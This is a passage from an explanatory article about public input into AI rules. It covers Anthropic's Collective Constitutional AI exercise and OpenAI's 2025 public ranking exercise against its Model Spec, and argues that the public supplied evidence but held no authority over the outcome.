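Developers have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on it. That model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

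Anthropic treated the model as research and didn't sell it, but the exercise had one small effect on a product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights, drawn from the public's suggestions, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes, left others for later and rejected some.

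A thousand people are enough to estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points if they are chosen at random. The bigger limitation is that each company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence but had no authority. A company could give a representative panel authority by promising in advance to follow its decision on a particular question, such as whether a chatbot may show ads to people asking about debt.

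Both exercises were about general-purpose chatbots, so they gave patients no say in nH Predict, job applicants no say in Workday's software and tenants no say in RealPage's.
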